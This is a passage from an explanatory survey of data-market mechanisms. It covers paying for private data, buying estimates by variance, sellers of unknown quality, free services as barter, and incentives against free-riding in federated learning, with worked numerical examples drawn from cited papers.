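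Roth and Schoenebeck mention in passing a small change that removes most of this problem. The collector codes the answers as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, estimates their average, and converts it back into a share. With the offers in the last column, this lowers the worst-case standard error from 0.185 to 0.105. A flat offer of $4 would need about $90 to match that, so knowing how costs are distributed saves the collector about $15. With this coding, the best rule also no longer pools people, except those whose data the collector is certain to buy.

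The saving depends on knowing the distribution of costs. If the collector has it wrong, the estimate is still right on average as long as the highest price covers everyone's costs, but the bill may exceed the budget. Even when the collector has the distribution right, the bill stays within budget only on average. Chen and colleagues suggest spending part of the money on learning the distribution first, and *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation* drops the assumption that the collector knows it.

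### Buying variance instead of records

Data providers may find it more natural to sell an estimate of a chosen accuracy than a single record. A university might survey 100 students or 1,000, and a patient might accept less money for giving a noisier answer. In *Accuracy for Sale*, Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2014) let the collector buy estimates by their variance. The collector publishes a short list of variance levels, and each provider states a price for an estimate at each level. These prices need not follow any formula. A university's cost per student might fall while a campus television advertisement brings in volunteers, then rise once it runs out of undergraduates and has to recruit professors.

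If provider i supplies an unbiased estimate with variance v_i, the best weights are proportional to 1/v_i and the combined variance is 1/Σ(1/v_i). For example, estimates with variances of 1 and 4 combine to give a variance of 0.8. Because the inverse variances add across providers, the collector can find the cheapest combination that meets its target with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The solution fixes the accuracy level of every provider except at most one, whose level the collector chooses at random.

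Each provider receives a fixed entrance reward plus the difference between what the other providers' estimates would cost without her and what they cost with her. Her stated prices affect this difference only through the assignment, so she does best by stating her true costs. The entrance reward is necessary because everyone has to supply an estimate, and the difference alone may not cover a provider's cost. The lottery can push the variance above the target, but the overshoot shrinks as providers are added. If the noisiest level has ten times the variance of the most precise one, 99 providers keep the overshoot within 10 per cent.

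This flexibility relies on the assumption that people's costs are unrelated to their data. Cummings, Ligett and colleagues make this assumption because Ghosh and Roth showed that an auction may be unable to compensate people for what their stated costs reveal about their data. Roth and Schoenebeck don't need the assumption because they don't count that disclosure as a cost.

### Buying data for a learning algorithm as it runs

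Some records matter more than others when the goal is a prediction rule rather than an average. A company that trains a disease classifier learns little from a patient whose case its current model already predicts well. In *Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement*, Abernethy, Chen and colleagues (2015) consider a setting where patients arrive one at a time and the collector sets prices based on the record and what the algorithm has learned so far. A patient sells if the price for her record is at least her cost. The algorithm then weights each purchased record by the inverse of its chance of being bought, as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

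The collector cannot quote a price for a record it has not seen, so Abernethy and colleagues suggest using a trusted intermediary such as a hospital. The collector sends the hospital a schedule of prices, the patient gives the hospital her record and her cost of sharing it, and the hospital passes the record on only if the price covers that cost.

With a budget of B, the expected error exceeds that of the best available rule by an amount of order √(γ/B), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how expensive the useful data are. Quadrupling the budget therefore halves the excess error. Standard learning theory gives the same relationship, with the number of records in place of the budget. The average cost of a record sets an upper limit on γ, but γ can be close to zero even when most records are expensive, provided that the informative ones are cheap. In that case, the link between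 costs and data, which biases a naive survey, helps the collector.

### When providers add their own noise

Most of these collectors see raw answers, so providers have to trust them. Cummings, Ligett and colleagues let people add noise before they sell, but assume that nobody can lie about how accurate the result is. *The Value of Privacy* (Wang, Ying and Zhang, 2018) considers a collector whom nobody trusts. The collector wants to know which of two possibilities is true, for example whether a new technology is any good. Each person has a private opinion that is correct with probability θ, and adds noise before reporting it. The collector knows how much people dislike losing privacy but cannot see how much noise they add, so it pays only people whose report agrees with the majority of the others. A noisier report agrees less often, which gives people a reason to add less noise.

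This makes privacy expensive to buy. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, opinions are correct 80 per cent of the time and the privacy cost is $1 per unit of ε. Their formula for the lowest possible payment gives $3.44 for ε = 0.1, although the privacy loss costs the person only 10 cents. A person who reports pure noise still agrees with the majority some of the time, and the collector cannot fine anyone for disagreeing. The collector therefore has to pay everyone a substantial amount before the incentive to be informative takes effect. FairQuery could buy a tiny ε from many people for a few cents each, but only because those people trusted the collector with their data.

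The best plan is to buy a moderate ε from few people. The most economical ε does not depend on how accurate the answer has to be, so a collector who wants more accuracy recruits more people on the same terms. In the illustration, the best ε is about 1.7, which costs about $9 per person. Paying about 31 people a total of about $290 keeps the chance of a wrong conclusion below 5 per cent, and paying 48 people a total of $440 keeps it below 1 per cent. Apart from a term that vanishes as the accuracy target tightens, the total is at most one person's payment above the theoretical minimum for schemes of this kind. The weak point is the assumption that privacy costs are linear, which there is little reason to believe at ε = 1.7.

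### Sellers who know how good their data are

*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) considers organisations that sell data and know more than the buyer about its quality. It ranks sellers by price per unit of information, which for an average is the price per sample multiplied by the variance of a sample. Suppose one seller asks $2 for samples with a variance of 1 and another asks $1 for samples with a variance of 4. Their scores are 2 and 4, and the lower score wins, so the buyer chooses the more expensive seller. The buyer pays the price that would make the winner's score equal the runner-up's, here $4 per sample, and buys the number of samples that is best for the buyer at that price. Because the winner's own bid does not affect what it receives, it has no reason to inflate its cost.

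A seller has a reason to exaggerate its quality if the buyer can't check it. The total payment depends only on the runner-up's score, so a winner that claimed half its true variance would receive the same money for half as many samples. Hu and colleagues let the buyer estimate the variance from the delivered data and pay nothing if it is clearly higher than the seller claimed. The test has to be lenient, because a strict comparison would reject honest sellers about half the time. As the buyer purchases more data, sellers' best reports approach the truth, and the buyer does almost as well as if it had known the quality in advance.

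Hu and colleagues simulated a buyer who wants to know how often an image classifier agrees with human labellers. Sellers differed in how many independent human labels they supplied per image, and could inflate that number by reusing labels. Without a test, a seller did best by exaggerating as much as possible. A strict test made sellers understate their quality considerably, while a lenient one kept the most profitable claim close to the truth. Buying everything from one seller is optimal here only because every seller's data measure the same quantity without bias. A buyer who suspects that each source is biased in its own way would want to buy from several.

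Sellers could instead prove their quality in advance with free samples, but Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan (2026) find in *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* that sellers may not do so. In their model, each seller decides how many samples to give away before it knows how good its data will be for a particular buyer. The buyer uses the samples only to judge quality, then buys from the seller with the lowest product of estimated variance and virtual cost.

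Giving away samples has two drawbacks for a seller. If its data are poor, the samples reveal it. If its data are good, the buyer needs fewer samples to reach the accuracy it wants, so the seller wins more often but sells less. For any number of sellers, there are conditions under which none of them offers free samples. Under any given conditions, though, every seller gives away the maximum once there are enough sellers. A buyer who faces only a few sellers therefore cannot count on free samples and may need to test the data after delivery.

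Both papers treat variance as a full description of quality, which is reasonable for estimating an average. *Beyond Second-Order Information* (Kim, Yun and Jang, 2026) shows that this fails for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes/no outcomes. It considers a clinic that chooses how much to spend on measuring each patient before predicting an outcome. Measurement errors with the same variance can lead to predictions of different quality, and errors with a smaller variance can even lead to worse predictions.

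Kim and colleagues therefore make the stronger assumption that paying more removes some independent noise from the measurement. If the clinic knows how that noise is distributed, it can add noise to an expensive measurement to see how a cheaper one would have performed. Its total excess loss over T patients then grows roughly as √T. If it doesn't know the distribution, it has to try each level of spending separately, and the loss grows roughly as T^(2/3). Over a million patients, ignoring constants, the loss would be 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. No method can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors.

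## The case for relying on the service: when a useful result is reason enough to join

The collectors in the last two sections have to pay because the people they buy from have no use for the results. But a patient with a rare disease would probably value a treatment more than anything a researcher could pay for her record. Cummings and colleagues apply the same reasoning to viewers who want better recommendations from Netflix or YouTube, and add that platforms often do not pay their users and commonly charge them.

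Surveys suggest that many patients think this way. Courbier, Dimond and Bros-Facer (2019), in *Share and protect our health data*, asked 2,013 rare-disease patients and relatives why they would share health data. They found that 97 per cent would share it to develop treatments for their own disease and 90 per cent to improve research and care for other diseases, but only 51 per cent for research outside medicine. When asked what would encourage them to join a project, from a list that did not include money, 69 per cent chose learning more about the disease and 62 per cent chose hearing the results.

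In a survey of 90 breast cancer patients in Germany, Flaucher, Ott and colleagues (2026) found that 82 would probably share data if it led to better treatment, but only 22 would do so for money (*Acceptance, Perceived Usefulness, and Data Sharing in Mobile Health Apps*).

Both surveys record what people say they would do, and both probably attracted people who were unusually willing to share their data. Courbier and colleagues recruited through patient organisations, and the breast cancer patients had just spent 16 minutes on a questionnaire without pay. Only about 43 per cent of the German public would share health data with public research institutions, and 29 per cent with private ones, according to *Health data sharing in Germany*. The case for relying on the service is therefore strongest where people have a personal stake in the result.

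### A free service as barter

Economists have a version of this argument that applies to almost any business. In *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026), every sale produces data as a by-product. The firm uses the data to predict things such as demand or costs, which helps it make a better product. Because each sale brings in data as well as money, a firm that values the data will accept a lower price.

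Suppose an app costs $2 a month per user to run, and each user's data are worth $2 a month to the company. The company can then give the app away without losing money. Farboodi and Veldkamp call this barter and treat a price of zero as a special case. In their model, part of the price of every product is data, so every customer receives a small discount. Official statistics count only the money, and Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate that including the data would have raised measured US GDP by 3 to 6 per cent a year between 2003 and 2018. That estimate covers everything firms learn from transactions, so it does not measure what people receive for their personal data.

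If a discount counts as payment, then companies that offer free services already pay for data, and the dispute is about whether they pay enough. In the model, they pay enough as long as firms compete and one firm's use of data does not harm another. When firms use data to take customers from each other, they collect too much of it. However, the model assumes that customers suffer no harm from losing privacy and that firms have no power over prices. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues dispute the second assumption when they describe the data market as a monopsony.

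### Revealing tastes for better recommendations

Recommendations are partly a personal benefit. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) attributes 80 per cent of nearly 97 billion hours of Netflix viewing to recommendations. Viewing would not necessarily fall by 80 per cent without personal data, since people would find something else to watch.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled the choices of two million American Netflix users. They estimated that engagement would fall by 12 per cent if Netflix replaced its system with a ranking by popularity, which needs no individual histories, and by 16 per cent if it recommended titles at random. Most of the team worked for Netflix, and they make no precise claim about what recommendations are worth to users, whose benefit does not necessarily rise in proportion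 to how much they watch.

Shoppers who reveal their tastes can also face higher prices. *Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers* (Ichihashi, 2019) models a shopper who doesn't know which of a seller's products suits her best. In the simplest version, there are two products, and she chooses a disclosure level δ, the probability that the seller correctly identifies the one she would prefer. At δ = 1/2 the seller is guessing, and at δ = 1 it always knows. The seller then recommends one product, and she sees what it is worth to her before deciding whether to buy.

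Suppose a seller recommends one of two pairs of headphones to a shopper. Each pair has a 40 per cent chance of suiting her, independently of the other, and is worth $20 to her if it suits her and $10 if it doesn't. The recommended pair suits her 40 per cent of the time if she reveals nothing and 64 per cent of the time if she reveals everything. How much she gains depends on when the seller sets the price.

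- **The seller sets the price after seeing how much she has revealed.** It charges $10 as long as the recommended pair suits her no more than half the time, because a price of $20 would lose too many sales. She can therefore reveal her tastes up to a δ of about 0.7. She pays $10 and gains about $5 on average, compared with $4 if she reveals nothing.
- **The seller commits to a price in advance.** Holding back can no longer lower the price, so she has no reason to do it. The seller expects her to reveal everything and charges $20. It earns $12.80 on average instead of $10, and she gains nothing.

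Ichihashi proves that committing never makes the seller worse off or the shopper better off. With many shoppers, each reveals everything because her own choice cannot move the price, but together they push it up, much as herders overgraze common land. In the example, a rule that capped δ at 0.7 would bring the price back down to $10. People's willingness to share data for a better service is therefore weak evidence that the exchange leaves them better off.

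### When everyone's data improve the result

Cummings and colleagues study the pooled benefit, in a model where a platform pays nobody and offers only a more accurate estimate. The estimator is the weighted average with noise from the first section. The platform announces the weights and η, and each person then decides whether to join. Person i joins if

f(σ²·Σw_j² + 2/η²) − c_i·w_i·η ≥ o.

The function f converts the variance of the estimate into a benefit that falls as the variance rises, and o is the value of staying out. The platform chooses the weights and η to minimize the variance while still making people want to join.

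Each additional participant makes joining more attractive to the others. Her data reduce the sampling error, which makes the result more useful. The result also depends less on each of the other participants, who therefore lose less privacy.

The second effect is large. With 100 people and η = 10, each person has an ε of 0.1, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 1,000 people, the platform can raise η to 100 while keeping everyone's ε at 0.1, which reduces the standard deviation to about 2 points. With only 10 people and η = 10, each has an ε of 1, so even someone with a cost rate of 1 loses $1 by joining. A service that attracts 1,000 people without payment may therefore need to offer money or a personal benefit to attract its first 10. *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition* models a similar effect, using the example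 of Facebook, which is more useful to people whose friends are on it.

### The best weights

Let G = f(variance) − o be how much more the service is worth than staying out. For a given η, the best weights follow from four observations.

1. The noise is fixed, so the platform only has to minimise the sum of the squared weights. Moving a little weight from a heavier person to a lighter one always reduces it. For example, weights of 0.03 and 0.01 add 0.0010 to the sum, while two weights of 0.02 add 0.0008. Without privacy costs, everyone would have the same weight.
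2. The joining condition limits each person's weight to G/(c_i·η). Someone with four times the cost rate has a quarter of the limit.
3. Two people who are both below their limits must have the same weight, W. Otherwise the platform could improve the estimate by moving weight from one to the other.
4. Nobody at her limit has a weight above W, because the platform would then move some of it to a person who is below hers.

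With K = G/η, the result is

w_i = W for people with low cost rates, and w_i = K/c_i for everyone else.

None of these shifts drives anyone away, because a lower variance raises G, which relaxes every limit. Cummings and colleagues prove this for any smooth, concave f. The best η has no simple formula in this model, so they suggest searching over possible values.

The solution gives everyone some weight because a platform that pays nobody saves nothing by dropping reluctant people, whereas a collector that pays can save money that way.

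The weights bias the result if people with high privacy costs give different answers from everyone else. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator gives these people's answers more weight, but here the platform has to give them less, to protect their privacy. The model avoids this bias by assuming that everyone's data come from the same distribution, whatever their cost rate.

### One hundred people without payment

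As in the first section, the population has 50 people with a cost rate of 1 and 50 with a rate of 4. The table holds the benefit fixed for illustration, although in the model it would rise as the estimate improved.

| Gain from the service over staying out | η | Weight, low-cost | Weight, high-cost | Privacy cost, low-cost | Privacy cost, high-cost | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
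| $0.40 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | $0.10 | $0.40 | 0.0225 | 0.150 |
| $0.20 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.005 | $0.15 | $0.20 | 0.0231 | 0.152 |
| $0.16 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.004 | $0.16 | $0.16 | 0.0234 | 0.153 |
| $0.08 | 5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | $0.08 | $0.08 | 0.0834 | 0.289 |
| $0.40 | 25 | 0.016 | 0.004 | $0.40 | $0.40 | 0.0066 | 0.081 |

With equal weights, everyone joins if the service is worth $0.40 more to them than staying out. Without a service, a collector who can't tell who has a low cost rate would have to pay each of the 100 people $0.40 for the same estimate, or $40 in total. Offering the service can be much cheaper because the collector produces the estimate once and can share it with any number of people.

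If the gain is halved to $0.20, everyone still joins, and the variance rises only from 0.0225 to about 0.0231. High-cost people can now have a weight of at most 0.20/(4 × 10) = 0.005 each, so together they take a quarter of the total weight, and the low-cost half get 0.015 each. But in the earlier example where the two halves answer differently, these weights would centre the estimates on 40 per cent instead of 50.

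Below $0.16, no set of weights keeps everyone willing to take part at η = 10, so the platform has to add more noise. At $0.08 it must halve η, and the standard deviation nearly doubles.

In the last row, the service is again worth $0.40, and the platform has chosen the η that makes the estimate most accurate. The standard deviation falls by almost half, but both groups have a privacy cost of $0.40, so they gain nothing from joining. FairQuery left low-cost sellers with a profit, but a platform that knows everyone's rate and optimizes only for accuracy can leave everyone with no net benefit.

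### Privacy limits that people have no reason to misstate

To apply the joining condition, each person needs to know how accurate the result will be, which means knowing everyone else's weight or working it out from their cost rates. Cummings and colleagues therefore offer a simpler variant, in which each person has a maximum privacy cost that she will accept. Dividing that maximum by her cost rate gives a limit on ε, called τ_i. She joins if w_i·η is no more than τ_i, and otherwise declines however good the result is. The platform only has to promise her how much it will use her data.

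As before, the best weights are equal for people with loose limits and τ_i/η for everyone else, but this time there is a formula for the best η. With limits of 0.4 for half of the 100 people and 0.1 for the other half, the best η is 25, and the weights match the last row of the table. If the first half had no limit, the best η would still be only 90, which would give that half an ε of about 1.7. Raising η further would reduce the weight of the stricter half, and the extra sampling error would outweigh the reduction in noise.

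In this variant, people have no reason to lie about their limits, even though nobody pays them. A person who claims a stricter limit than her own only restricts the platform's choices, so the estimate can get worse but not better. If she claims a looser limit, the platform may either give her the same ε she would get by telling the truth or exceed what she can accept.

The argument works only because she does not mind privacy losses below the limit. If she minds every increase in ε, as in the first model, she gains by exaggerating. In the second row of the table, a low-cost person who claimed a rate of 4 would cut her privacy cost from $0.15 to $0.05, and the variance would rise by only about 0.1 per cent. If all 50 low-cost people did so, the platform would have to halve η, and the standard deviation would rise from 0.15 to 0.29.

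### Where the assumptions are weakest

The first model therefore needs a platform that already knows people's cost rates. Fallah and colleagues drop this assumption and add payments that encourage honest reports. A harder problem is that people may not have a stable cost rate to report. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, offered 610 people an AI shopping assistant that raised their earnings but might leak their data to a pricing algorithm, which would make them a worse offer. When people knew that the chance of a leak was 30 per cent, about half accepted, roughly as many as in a comparison group where a lottery imposed the same expected loss without any leak. When they knew only that the chance lay between 10 and 50 per cent, fewer accepted than in the comparison group. How much people mind a privacy risk seems to depend partly on how precisely the collector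 describes it, which is an argument for stating a definite limit.

The model gives everyone the same f, so everyone values accuracy equally. But 51 per cent of rare-disease respondents would share data for research outside medicine, which suggests that people value accuracy differently. The model also leaves out altruism. Participants in *Patient Experiences of Digital Technology Use in Interstitial Lung Disease (PRODIGY-ILD Study)* wanted their data to help other people with the same illness, and some might join a study that offered them nothing.

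Both variants assume the data are true. This is plausible when the benefit is personal, because a viewer who invents a watch history gets recommendations that don't fit her tastes. The incentive to be truthful is much weaker when the benefit is pooled. With equal weights, one false answer among 100 moves the estimate by at most one percentage point, while the noise has a standard deviation of 14 points. A patient embarrassed by her answer could lie and still get a result that is almost as good.

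Finally, the model assumes that people who stay out do not get the improved result. A platform can enforce this with an account and a password, but a hospital that publishes its findings cannot, so outsiders share the benefit and have less reason to contribute. Personal benefits can also fail to motivate people who can use a service without revealing anything. In *The Source of Data Value*, Liu, Lu and Wang (2026) model an online marketplace that offers shoppers' data to two competing sellers, while shoppers remain free to buy anonymously. If only one seller has the data, a shopper gains nothing by revealing her tastes, because the seller cannot promise her a better price in advance. She would still lose some privacy, so every shopper withholds her data. This result holds only if every shopper minds losing privacy, however slightly.

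## Free-riding, and accuracy as the reward for contributing

The main objection to relying on a pooled benefit is *free-riding*, or enjoying a result built from other people's data while contributing little or nothing. Each provider bears the full burden of her contribution, while most of its value goes to others. Cummings and colleagues assume that people who don't join are shut out, which solves only part of the problem because someone can still join and contribute as little as possible.

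Much of the research on this problem concerns federated learning, in which the data stay on participants' own devices. Google introduced the method publicly to improve word predictions on phone keyboards while protecting users' privacy. A server sends a model to every participant. Each participant improves it using her own data and sends back the changes, and the server averages them and starts another round. Everyone normally receives the same final model. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) describes how free-riders exploit this. Some send back the model unchanged, and others add a little noise so that it looks like real work. Training usually still succeeds, but produces a worse model.

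### Why sharing can leave the total unchanged

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, work out how much data each participant would contribute. In a simple version of their model, m data points give an accuracy of

a(m) = 1 − 2/√m,

or zero if m is below 4. Suppose 100 hospitals want the same diagnostic model, and one hospital's scans are as useful as another's. Labelling a scan costs 0.001, in units where a perfect model is worth 1.

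A hospital working alone chooses the number of scans to label, m, to maximise accuracy minus labelling cost, 1 − 2/√m − 0.001m. One more scan raises accuracy by about 1/m^(3/2). At m = 100 this gain has fallen to 0.001, the cost of labelling a scan. The hospital therefore labels 100 scans and reaches an accuracy of 0.80 at a cost of 0.10, for a net benefit of 0.70.

If the hospitals pool their scans and all receive the resulting model, the same calculation applies to the total. Once the pool holds 100 scans, another one is worth no more to any single hospital than it costs, so the total stays at 100. The next scan would be worth about 0.1 to the 100 hospitals together, a hundred times its cost, but the hospital that paid for it would receive only a hundredth of that value.

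If every hospital still labelled 100 scans, the pool would hold 10,000 and accuracy would be 0.98. This would not last, because any hospital could stop labelling, save 0.10 and lose only about 0.0001 in accuracy.

With identical costs, the hospitals could divide the 100 scans in any way. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if costs differ, the provider with the lowest cost collects all the data. If the task is too expensive for that provider alone, nobody collects any. The paper's example is a law that forces makers of self-driving cars to share their driving data. Each company might respond by driving fewer test miles, and the cars would be no safer than before.

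Free-riding raises the hospitals' average net benefit from 0.70 to about 0.80, because they get the same accuracy as before and share the cost of 100 scans. But they miss out on the better model they could have had.

### Accuracy shaping

Karimireddy and colleagues propose *accuracy shaping*, in which the server gives each provider a model whose quality depends on how much data that provider contributed. A provider working alone would collect an amount m*, here 100 scans.

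1. Up to m*, the provider needs no encouragement, so the server returns a model trained only on that provider's own data.
2. Beyond m*, another scan would raise the accuracy of the provider's own model by less than it costs. The server makes up the difference by using other providers' data to improve the model, so that each extra scan earns just over 0.001 in accuracy.
3. The server cannot offer more accuracy than all the data together can produce. At the contribution where the reward reaches that ceiling, m^max, the provider receives the full model.

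The model that provider i receives therefore has an accuracy of

- a(m_i) if m_i is at most m_i*,
- a(m_i*) + c_i·(m_i − m_i*) if m_i is between m_i* and m_i^max,
- a(total) if m_i is at least m_i^max,

where c_i is the cost per data point, plus a tiny bonus so that contributing more is always slightly better.

In the example, a hospital that labels 200 scans receives a model with an accuracy of 0.90, compared with the 0.86 it would have reached alone. The hospitals keep labelling until each has done about 288 scans. At that point the reward, 0.70 + 0.001 × 288, equals 0.988, the highest accuracy possible with the whole pool of 28,800 scans.

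Without money or compulsion, no rule can get more data from the hospitals than accuracy shaping does. A hospital can always leave and get a payoff of 0.70 on its own, and its model can't be more accurate than the full pool allows. At a pooled accuracy of 0.988, it will therefore label at most (0.988 − 0.70)/0.001 = 288 scans. Accuracy shaping reaches that limit. It also meets a strict form of the participation constraint, under which a provider's model is at least as accurate as one trained on its own data, whatever the provider contributes.

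However, the hospitals gain nothing by taking part. Each has a net benefit of 0.70, the same as working alone and less than the 0.80 they average when they free-ride. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that the entire gain from working together goes into a more accurate model, which benefits the people who use it. That is a sensible aim for a regulator who cares about road safety, but it is less attractive to the companies that have to collect the data.

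Accuracy shaping can also make projects worthwhile that nobody would attempt alone. If a scan cost 0.04, a hospital working alone would do best with about 9 scans, but these would cost slightly more than the resulting model was worth. Under accuracy shaping, 100 such hospitals could each label about 24 scans and reach an accuracy of 0.96. However, if nobody contributes, the server has nothing to offer as a reward, so contributing nothing is also an equilibrium. The server can prevent this by contributing some data itself.

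### When the server doesn't know the costs

The server needs to know each provider's cost to set that provider's reward. Suppose half of the 100 hospitals have a cost of 0.001 per scan and half a cost of 0.004. If the server knows which is which, the low-cost hospitals label about 286 scans each, the high-cost hospitals label about 115, and all of them get a model with 0.986 accuracy. If the server doesn't know, a low-cost hospital can claim to be high-cost, label about 115 scans and get the same model, which raises its net benefit from 0.70 to 0.87.

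The server prevents this by making the high-cost terms unattractive to low-cost hospitals. Under the rule that Karimireddy and colleagues derive for two cost levels, the high-cost hospitals in this example label about 59 scans and receive a model with an accuracy of 0.76. The low-cost hospitals label almost as many scans as before and receive the full model, with an accuracy of 0.985. Total data falls by about 14 per cent, which hardly affects the best model, but half the hospitals receive a much worse one. If low-cost hospitals are rare enough, the server gives them an information rent instead, because restricting everyone else would lose too much data.

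### Withholding a model that costs nothing to copy

The server can copy the best model for free once it is trained, so giving a hospital a worse one saves no money and may harm its patients. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* accepts that, once the data exist, sharing them with everyone is best for society. The argument for withholding is that providers would not produce much of the data if they expected to get the model anyway.

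This defence is strongest when the server knows the costs, because everybody then contributes enough to earn the full model and the server never carries out its threat. It is weaker when costs are hidden, because the high-cost hospitals in the example did nothing wrong but receive a worse model so that others have no reason to lie about their costs.

The threat to withhold accuracy also has to be believable. Karimireddy and colleagues assume the server always does what it announced. A company selling access to a model might do so, but a health ministry would find it hard to give a small hospital a deliberately weakened diagnostic tool. If the hospitals expect the ministry to relent, they will free-ride. The case for withholding accuracy is even weaker for by-product data such as pharmacy records, because the reward can persuade people to share the records but not to produce more of them.

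The server can easily weaken a model by training it on less data or adding noise to it. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, train each participant's model only partially on the pooled data, and give better models to those who join early, since early participants risk receiving nothing if the project fails. Simply dividing the reward by how late someone joins can leave latecomers worse off than working alone. If two parties' data are worth 0.2 each separately and 1 together, each earns 0.5, but dividing the latecomer's reward by five leaves 0.1, less than the 0.2 their own data are worth. The method therefore guarantees everyone at least the value of their own data.

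### When participants need different data

*One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) studies participants whose data differ, unlike the hospitals' interchangeable scans in the example. Each participant wants to reach a target accuracy while contributing as little data as possible. In the paper, an arrangement is *stable* if no participant could contribute less and still reach her target.

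A stable arrangement may not exist. In one example, three participants form a ring, and each can reach her target if either she or the person before her takes a sample. One sample satisfies only two of them, so at least two people must take one. But whichever two do, one comes directly after the other and could stop. The third participant would then no longer be satisfied and would have to start, which would allow someone else to stop, and so on.

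Where stable arrangements exist, they can require far more data than necessary. Suppose one participant's data are useful to everyone, but she can easily reach her own target with other people's data. The plan that needs the least data has her contribute most of it, and she has no reason to accept that. With k participants, the best stable arrangement can need on the order of √k times as much data as that plan, or roughly 10 times as much for 100 participants. But when accuracy rises in proportion to contributions and participants rely mainly on their own data, everyone has to contribute, and the best stable arrangement also needs the least data.

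Blum and colleagues tested how tempting it is for participants to contribute less data. Four participants, each with 1,600 training images of handwritten letters, trained a shared model that had to reach 70 per cent accuracy for each of them. Working alone, nobody reached that target with half of her images or fewer. With the standard averaging method, one participant who used only a quarter of her images still had a 94 per cent chance of reaching it. When the server shifted work from participants who had met their targets to those who had not, that chance fell to 45 per cent, which made cutting back riskier but still tempting.

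Free-riding can be especially wasteful when participants see different kinds of cases. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) gives an example in which 98 per cent of Alice's cases are of one kind, 98 per cent of Bob's are of another, and both people need examples of each kind. If they take one sample each, they have a 96 per cent chance of covering both kinds. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs about 160 samples for the same chance, because only 2 per cent of her cases are of the second kind. Neither can do better by changing only their own contribution, so this arrangement can persist.

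### When participants choose their own privacy

A provider can also free-ride by sharing data that are too noisy to be useful. In the model of Bassily and colleagues, only those who share data see the estimate. Each participant adds her own noise and wants to minimise the estimate's variance plus her privacy cost, c·ε.

With k participants, one person's noise adds 2/(k²ε²) to the variance. If she considers only her own interests, she chooses ε = (4/(k²c))^(1/3). But her noise makes the estimate less accurate for everyone, so the best ε for the group is (4/(kc))^(1/3), which is larger by a factor of k^(1/3).

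With 1,000 people and c = 1, a person acting in her own interest chooses an ε of about 0.016. If everyone does this, the estimate has a variance of 7.9. The best ε for the group is about 0.16, which gives a variance of 0.08. Someone who relies only on her own yes/no answer has a variance of at most 0.25, so people would leave a group in which everyone chooses her own ε. At the higher ε, each person loses 0.08 from variance and 0.16 from reduced privacy. The total of 0.24 is just low enough to keep her in the group if she would lose 0.25 by staying out.

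Bassily and colleagues compare three arrangements: participants choose both whether to join and how much noise to add, a central designer decides everything, or the designer sets one ε for all and people decide only whether to join. When participants choose everything, the variance and the total cost can exceed the best achievable by a factor that grows as n^(2/3), where n is the number of people who could join. The factor grows this fast when privacy costs fall quickly as the group grows, for example because encryption hides everything except the combined result. It is only a constant when costs rise quickly with group size, because sharing then helps very little under any arrangement.

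If everyone gets the same ε and can choose whether to join, the total cost is always within a constant factor of the minimum. For large groups, as long as privacy costs do not rise too fast with group size, that factor is at most (c_max/c_min)^(2/3), or about 2.5 if the most sensitive person has four times the cost rate of the least sensitive. So the extra cost comes mainly from letting people choose their own ε, and letting them refuse to join adds little.

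The designer still has to know people's cost rates and choose ε carefully. In an example from Bassily and colleagues, four people have a cost rate of 0.1 and a fifth has a rate of 0.4. A common ε of about 1.7 minimises the group's total cost, but the fifth person would be slightly better off staying out, so she wouldn't take part. The designer has to settle for an ε that she will accept.

### Exchanging data one for one

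*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* offers a simpler remedy for organisations that cannot pay each other, such as hospitals that may not sell patient records. Each pair swaps equal amounts, up to the smaller of their two collections. A participant who collects x_i samples ends up with

t_i = x_i + Σ min(x_i, x_j), summed over the other participants.

A hospital that has labelled fewer scans than every other hospital receives one scan from each of them for every extra scan it labels. With 100 identical hospitals, a hospital that labels one scan fewer than the others therefore ends up with 100 fewer scans. This allows the hospitals to sustain about 22 scans each, the number that maximizes their total net benefit.

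| Arrangement | Scans per hospital | Scans behind each model | Accuracy | Net benefit per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Unconditional sharing | 1 on average | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 on average |
| Unconditional sharing, if all still gave 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy shaping | 288 | 28,800 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| One-for-one exchange, best equilibrium | 22 | 2,150 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

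Accuracy shaping uses 13 times as much data as the exchange to raise accuracy by three percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the model matters to people outside the group. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) shows that payments based on each participant's average contribution also push some of them to provide more data than is best for the group.

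One-for-one exchange also withholds data from those who collect less, but the penalty can be mild. With the two cost levels used earlier, the high-cost hospitals would label about 9 scans each and the low-cost hospitals about 19. Their models would have accuracies of 0.93 and 0.95 respectively, compared with 0.76 and 0.985 under accuracy shaping with hidden costs.

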